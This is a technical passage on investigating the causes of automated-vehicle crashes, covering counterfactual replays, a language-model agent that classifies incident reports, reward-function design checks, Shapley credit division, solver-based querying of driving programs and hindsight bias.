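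Another difficulty is that other road users follow fixed paths in DVCA's simulations. If the car brakes earlier in the replay, a real pedestrian might stop or run, but the simulated one carries on as before. The longer the replay continues after the change, the less it shows about what would really have happened.

All of these tools need either the software or its internal messages. Companies have both and could run such tests on their own crashes, but outsiders usually have only a short written report.

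### Sorting 2,168 incidents by cause

CRASH, a language-model agent introduced in 2026, uses such reports to assign each incident a primary cause. It attributed 64 per cent of 2,168 incidents involving automated vehicles to perception or planning.

There are too many incidents to replay, but a language model can usefully sort them by what the reports describe, such as the type of collision or the movements of the vehicles. It may not be able to sort them by the cause inside the software, because the reports may not include it. Waymo's account of its collision with a gate arm in Los Angeles is fairly detailed, but it doesn't establish whether the car's predictions or its rules were at fault. A shorter account would not rule out a detection failure either.

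Reports can also omit the most important event. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, so no person or program reading them could have identified the side-impact error that led to it.

If experts read the same reports and agree with the agent, that shows it reads them as an expert would, but both may be guessing about facts the reports leave out. A stronger test would give the agent only the first reports of crashes that investigators later examined in detail, and compare its answers with their findings. There are few such crashes, and they are more serious than most, so even this test would leave the error rate for ordinary incidents uncertain.

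A rule that each incident has one primary cause creates another problem, which better reports would not solve. Sun and colleagues' results show how large it can be. In the 103 simulated accidents that ACAV could explain, it found 264 causes, or about 2.6 per accident:

| Cause | Accidents in which ACAV found it | Possible share if each accident had only one label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car out of control | 103 | 6 to 100% |
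| Unsafe speed | 67 | 0 to 65% |
| Wrong forecast of a path | 51 | 0 to 50% |
| Wrongly ignored road user | 26 | 0 to 25% |
| Bad driving decision | 17 | 0 to 17% |

ACAV recorded the car as out of control in every accident because all of them took place in simulated rain or snow. If the last error before impact were treated as the primary cause, loss of control could be the primary cause of all 103 accidents. If the first error were used instead, it might be the primary cause of only those accidents, at least six, in which ACAV found no other cause. The 64 per cent attributed to perception or planning could also depend on this choice, since a crash with both a late detector and a slow planner can count only once.

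The combined figure also covers two categories that need different repairs. Better detectors would help with one and better priorities with the other, so a company that knew only the total could not tell which to work on. Such statistics would be more useful if the agent could assign several causes to an incident, or answer that the cause is not clear from the report. Regulators could also use the share of incidents with the second answer to estimate how much their reporting forms leave out.

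## Testing whether a different objective would have prevented a crash

To find out whether a car with a different objective would have stopped, engineers with access to the software can change the objective and keep everything else the same. Neither a written report nor a module-by-module replay shows this, and the answer is still unknown for Waymo's drives into floodwater and closed lanes.

### The procedure

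The test has five steps:

1. Take the description of the scene that the planner received during the incident, and keep its errors and delays.
2. Change one part of the objective, such as the cost of a collision, and record the new value and the reason for choosing it.
3. Replay the incident from a stated moment, once with the old objective and once with the new one.
4. Let the other road users react to what the car does.
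5. Run the new objective on ordinary drives and count what it makes worse.

This tests the objective because the planner gets the same flawed information it had on the road, rather than idealised substitutes as in DVCA.

The recorded description is valid only until the car does something it didn't do in the real incident. If the car brakes in the replay, its cameras would have recorded the scene from a different position. From then on, engineers have to simulate the description with the same faults. If the detector listed a pedestrian half a second late in the incident, the simulated detector should be half a second late too.

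The run with the old objective is a control. If the car does not crash in that run, the replay has failed to reproduce the incident, so a safe run with the new objective is not evidence that the new objective would have prevented the crash.

The result of a replay can depend on when it starts. In the Santa Monica crash, a new objective could have changed little once the girl was in view, so the replay would have to start early enough for the planner to choose a lower speed.

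The result can also depend on whether other road users react to the car. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared learned planners in a simulator based on recorded drives. Its planner scored 1.7 points higher than the best earlier learned planner when the other vehicles stuck to their recorded paths, and 7.9 points higher when they reacted. The measured difference between two objectives could change just as much.

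The ordinary drives should include easy ones. In a simulation in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a car with a flawed objective crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Engineers who tested only difficult scenes would have missed this crash.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner chooses between braking, which has a penalty of 1 point, and driving on, which has a penalty of p × K points. p is the estimated probability of a collision and K is the penalty for a collision. The planner brakes if p × K exceeds 1.

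In the crash, p was 0.01 and K was 50, so the planner drove on. An accurate estimate would have been 0.6.

| Change | p | K | p × K | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | Drives on |
| Correct the estimate | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | Brakes |
| Raise the collision cost | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Brakes |
| Raise the collision cost, but with a worse original estimate | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | Drives on |

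The original estimate of 0.01 and the collision cost both pass the but-for test. But the estimate was too low by a factor of 60, so it would be odd to blame the crash on the objective alone. The replay shows only that a more cautious objective would have made up for the error. If the estimate had been 0.001, raising K to 500 would not have prevented the crash, so the objective would have failed the test. Whether the objective passes therefore depends on how bad the estimate was and on how large a change the investigator allows.

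Raising K also makes the car brake needlessly more often. The planner brakes whenever p is above 1/K, so raising K from 50 to 500 lowers the threshold from 0.02 to 0.002. Suppose that p lies between those two values in 1,000 ordinary moments, and that the estimates are accurate and average 0.005. With K at 50, the car drives on every time and has about 5 collisions. With K at 500, it brakes every time, which prevents those collisions if braking always works, but about 995 of the stops are unnecessary.

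Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than an unnecessary stop. If it is 500 times as bad, braking adds 1,000 penalty points but avoids 2,500. If it is only 50 times as bad, the same 1,000 points avoid only 250. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they added action suppression to deal with false alarms. Replaying one crash can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because the replay includes none of the 995 unnecessary stops.

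### Dividing the credit between two repairs

When either repair would have prevented the crash, a standard way to divide the credit between them is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort. Engineers would add the repairs one at a time, in every possible order, and record the difference each repair makes when it is added. A repair's Shapley value is the average of those differences over all the orders.

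For n repairs, the value of repair i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other repairs, and v(S) is 1 if the repairs in S prevent the crash and 0 if they do not.

In the worked example there are two orders. If engineers correct the estimate first, the car brakes, and raising K adds nothing. If they raise K first, correcting the estimate adds nothing. Each repair therefore gets one half. The next table varies the estimates and always raises K from 50 to 500:

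| Estimate before and after repair | What prevents the crash | Credit for the estimate | Credit for the collision cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, corrected to 0.6 | Either repair | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.001, corrected to 0.6 | Only correcting the estimate | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001, improved to 0.01 | Only both repairs together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The credit is the same whether either repair alone is enough or the car needs both. An engineer needs to tell these cases apart, because a single repair prevents the crash only in the first. The degrees of causation in *AUDITA* distinguish them. Each fault would have a degree of one if either repair is enough, and one half if the car needs both.

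The division also leaves out the needless stops, since v records only whether the car crashed. It depends on the size of the repair too. Raising K to 90 instead of 500 gives 0.9 in the original crash, too little to make the car brake, so the collision cost would get no credit.

The credit also depends on how engineers list the repairs. If the bad estimate came from both the detector and the forecast, and repairing either would have been enough, listing them separately gives three sufficient repairs, each with one third of the credit. The estimate's combined credit rises from one half to two thirds, though nothing about the crash has changed. Shapley values can be a useful summary for engineers who have already agreed on a list of repairs, but they are a poor basis for dividing blame.

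### Checking an objective without a replay

Engineers can find some faults in an objective by calculating how it scores different outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The planner's objective is its reward function, which takes the place of a cost function.

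The researchers, most of them at Bosch or the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving and examined ten of them in detail. They proposed eight checks:

| Check | What goes wrong | Finding or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example to keep the car in the middle of its lane |
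| Wrong order | The reward ranks an outcome above one that people clearly prefer | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The car can earn reward through bad behaviour | A racing car stayed in the centre of the track when another line was faster |
| Missing factors | The reward ignores something that matters | Paying for progress but ignoring passengers' comfort |
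| Redundant factors | The reward counts the same harm twice | Penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the car drives well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the top four checks shows that a reward is flawed. The other four are warnings.

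One reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, ranked outcomes in the wrong order. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. For a trip of 1 kilometre, the researchers calculated a score of 1,003 for arriving safely, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. The reward still favoured avoiding a crash, because arriving safely scored the most, but even a car that was certain to crash halfway would score more by setting off than by staying parked.

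### The crash rates these rewards would accept

Two of the nine rewards did rank staying parked above a crash, so the researchers calculated how much risk they would accept. One was for crossing a junction. Its scores were 0.8 for crossing safely, −1 for waiting until time ran out and −10.1 for crashing. If q is the share of crossings that succeed, setting off and waiting score the same when

0.8q − 10.1(1 − q) = −1,

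which gives q = 0.835. Setting off therefore scores better than waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. That is one collision every 110 metres.

The stricter reward would still allow one collision per kilometre, about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The collision penalty in the junction reward would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 just to rule out crashing more often than those drivers.

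These figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and none came from a robotaxi. But the differences are so large that better assumptions would be unlikely to make the rewards acceptable.

The small penalties serve a practical purpose early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. Either seems better than leaving the penalty low, because the finished car would then still have the low penalty in its objective.

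Their method for finding loopholes is the most useful check after a crash. It compares the score of what the car did with the score of the same drive after making the smallest change that removes the harm. For the Cruise crash, engineers could score pulling over against staying still, with the collision described as a side impact, as it was in the software at the time. Without simulating any traffic, they could then tell whether the objective ranked the harmful manoeuvre higher.

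### Later work on rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found similar problems, including rewards that ignored the driving context, and called for a standard way to validate rewards. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing the reward as a formal model so that designers can verify it before training.

Some newer reward functions still penalise collisions only lightly. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one that gives 100 points for arriving and deducts 50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a car scores better on average by setting off than by staying parked if it arrives on more than one trip in three and crashes on the rest. This calculation leaves out the reward's smaller terms and any limit on risk outside the reward, so it does not show that the trained car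 drives badly.

Jaeger and colleagues simplified the reward instead. Their car scores the percentage of the route it completes, with reductions for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the trip and subtracts one point. An older reward gave cars points for standing still at red lights, and they sometimes learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. The new reward removes this loophole, but it still fails the check on order, because a car that crashes halfway scores about 49 and a parked car scores zero.

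*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) turns the check on order into a score. A person ranks the two outcomes in each pair, and the researchers count the pairs for which the reward gives the same order (P) and the opposite order (Q). If there are no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, a completed trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that completes 90 per cent of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Suppose a person disagrees with this but accepts the rest of the ranking. The risky car, the parked car, a completed trip and a certain crash form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as the person does and one the other way, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This score is fairly high even though the reward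 misranks the pair that tests how much risk is acceptable. Changing the value of a crash to −100 lowers the risky car's average to −1 and raises the score to 1.

In a study with 11 practitioners, access to this score raised their success rate at choosing good rewards by 41 per cent. The task was a simple game, so the result may not carry over to driving.

A better reward can prevent many simulated crashes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the collision rate in dense traffic was 61.9 per cent with a simple reward and 38.8 per cent with one that took more account of risk. That is a reduction of more than a third, but 38.8 per cent is far too high for a real road.

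### Avoidable and unavoidable planner failures

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) developed a replay method similar to the procedure above in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. Their planner received the true positions of all the vehicles, so perception could not be at fault.

After each simulated collision, the researchers rewound the scene by two seconds, an interval based on human reaction times. They tried up to 100 combinations of the planner's settings and let the other vehicles react. If any combination prevented the collision, they classified the failure as avoidable by that planner. Otherwise, they handed the car to a cautious substitute driver, which repeatedly sampled 30 actions and chose the one with the lowest estimated chance of a later collision. If the substitute crashed too, they classified the failure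 as unavoidable.

They ran 15,000 tests for each row of this table:

| Junction scene | Other drivers' behaviour | Collisions | Avoidable with new settings | Avoidable only by the substitute | Unavoidable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
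| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

New settings would have prevented about half of the collisions in each row. But the researchers searched for settings separately after each collision, so the 75 in the second row might need many different combinations, and a planner can use only one at a time.

"Unavoidable" is also too strong a word. The simulated car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could slow by 1 metre per second every second, so it could always stop within the two seconds. In most of the collisions called unavoidable, another vehicle probably drove into it or the substitute driver chose badly. The researchers found some in which another car left its lane and headed straight for the tested car. A longer rewind might have let the tested car keep out of the other car's way.

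The settings also covered more than the objective. One controlled braking, and the other two controlled how wide an area the planner checked for other vehicles. In one collision, the car ahead stopped in a bend, and the tested car braked but then accelerated into it because the planner was checking too narrow an area. A wider area should have prevented the collision, but the researchers warn that it could make the planner drive worse elsewhere. Testing for that would require the ordinary drives in the last step of the procedure.

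### Questioning the program

Another method changes the scene and keeps the objective fixed. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua et al., 2023) presents a tool that lets an investigator query a decision program about a crash.

The investigator starts with the car's log and replaces a recorded value, such as another car's position, with a range. The tool then traces every path the program could take for values in that range and writes each path as a set of logical conditions. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether all the conditions can hold at once. The investigator can ask whether the car *might* have waited (in at least one case) or *would* have waited (in every case). The solver covers the whole range, including cases that a thousand simulations could miss.

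The researchers trained three simulated cars with different rewards and put them in the same situation. Another car signalled a right turn, the tested car entered the junction without the right of way, and the other car went straight on and hit it.

| Car | What the reward favoured | Might it have waited if the other car's signal had been different? | Might it have waited if the signal and position had been different? |
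| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashing | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
| Pathological | Crashing | No | Yes |

The answers to the two questions distinguish three objectives that had produced the same action. The tool took about eight seconds to answer the question about the signal, and two to five minutes to answer the one that also covered a range of positions.

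All three cars entered the junction, including the standard one, so replacing the impatient car's reward with the standard reward would not have prevented this crash. The impatient reward therefore fails the but-for test. A court might still treat the makers of the impatient and standard cars very differently. The method is good at showing the priorities behind a decision, which can matter for blame even when different priorities would have led to the same collision.

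The tool examines only the decision and does not simulate what happens next. The investigator needs the program and its logs, and the program must always give the same output for the same input. The researchers had not yet extended the tool to deep neural networks, so it cannot be used on most current systems.

### Objectives inside a network

A network trained to copy human driving has no collision penalty that engineers can raise from 50 to 500. They can retrain it to be more cautious, but the training may also change how it recognises pedestrians. If the retrained car stops, either change could be the reason.

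Engineers can reduce this problem by freezing the layers that interpret the scene and retraining only those that choose the manoeuvre. This works only if the network's layers are divided reasonably cleanly between those two jobs. Engineers should also retrain a second copy in the same way with the old objective, since extra training alone might prevent the crash.

Even with perfect perception, which objective performs better can depend on the training settings. Jaeger and colleagues gave their planners true positions from the simulator and compared their simple reward with the older one. When each training update used 256 examples, the average driving score over five training runs was 34 with the older reward and 21 with the new one. With 1,024 examples per update, the averages were 2 and 38. A test that used only one of these settings could therefore have favoured either objective.

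A better long-term solution is to train the planner to predict each consequence separately, such as the chance of a collision and the length of a delay. The planner then applies the weights only when it chooses a manoeuvre, so engineers can change them without retraining it. Knox and colleagues describe such methods as promising for driving. However, the planner chooses among ways of driving it has already learned, which may not include the one the new weights would favour.

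### Several objectives that fit the same driving

If engineers don't know a car's objective, they can try to infer it from how the car drives, but more than one objective will usually fit. In the worked example, planners with K at 50 and K at 80 behave differently only when p is between 0.0125 and 0.02, which may never happen in a record of thousands of drives.

Some differences between objectives, such as doubling every term, never change the car's choices. Muslimani and colleagues prove that certain bonuses for moving between situations also leave the ranking of drives unchanged, provided that the drives begin in the same way. Investigators therefore need to know whether the candidate objectives would have led to different behaviour in the crash, but they don't need to identify the one true objective.

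In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose handling this uncertainty by treating the reward that designers wrote as evidence of what those designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, a system using this method plans cautiously, taking into account the other objectives that fit the evidence. For example, a reward written for city streets is weak evidence of what its designers wanted beside a closed freeway lane.

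Investigators could replay a crash with every candidate objective that fits the car's earlier driving. If the car crashes with all of them, investigators can reach a conclusion without knowing which objective is correct. If it crashes with only some, they need recordings of other situations in which the candidates would produce different driving.

### Hindsight

After a crash, you can nearly always find an objective that would have prevented it. In the worked example, any K above 1/p makes the car brake. If the estimate p was 0.001, a K of 1,001 is enough. Finding such a value shows very little unless there was a good reason to choose it before the crash.

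Knox and colleagues similarly warn that when designers adjust a reward until a car drives well, the reward may suit the situations they tested and have unknown effects elsewhere. They do accept designers changing it when a test shows that it failed to measure something important. By that standard, a crash is a good reason to add a missing penalty for dragging a pedestrian, but not to raise K to whatever value would have stopped the car. Engineers should choose the new value before the replay, then test it on incidents they didn't use to choose it.

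They could base the value on money, as the same researchers suggest. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a needless hard stop costs $10 in delay and added risk, K for a fatal collision is 1.16 million, and the car should brake whenever the chance of a fatal collision exceeds about one in a million. An ADS probably can't estimate such small chances reliably, so it would keep braking needlessly. A lower K may therefore compensate for poor estimates rather than reflect a judgement that a life is worth less, which makes it harder still to blame the objective alone.

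Hindsight also distorts how people judge p. A collision will still follow an accurate estimate of 0.01 once in 100 times, so the crash does not prove the estimate wrong. To check the estimate, engineers could collect other moments when the software estimated about 0.01, simulate each one without braking and count the collisions. If about 1 in 100 simulations ends in a collision, the estimates are sound and the remaining question is whether K was too low. If 60 in 100 do, the estimates are at fault. The moments should come from scenes like the one in the crash, because the software can be accurate on average and still badly underestimate the risk outside a school.
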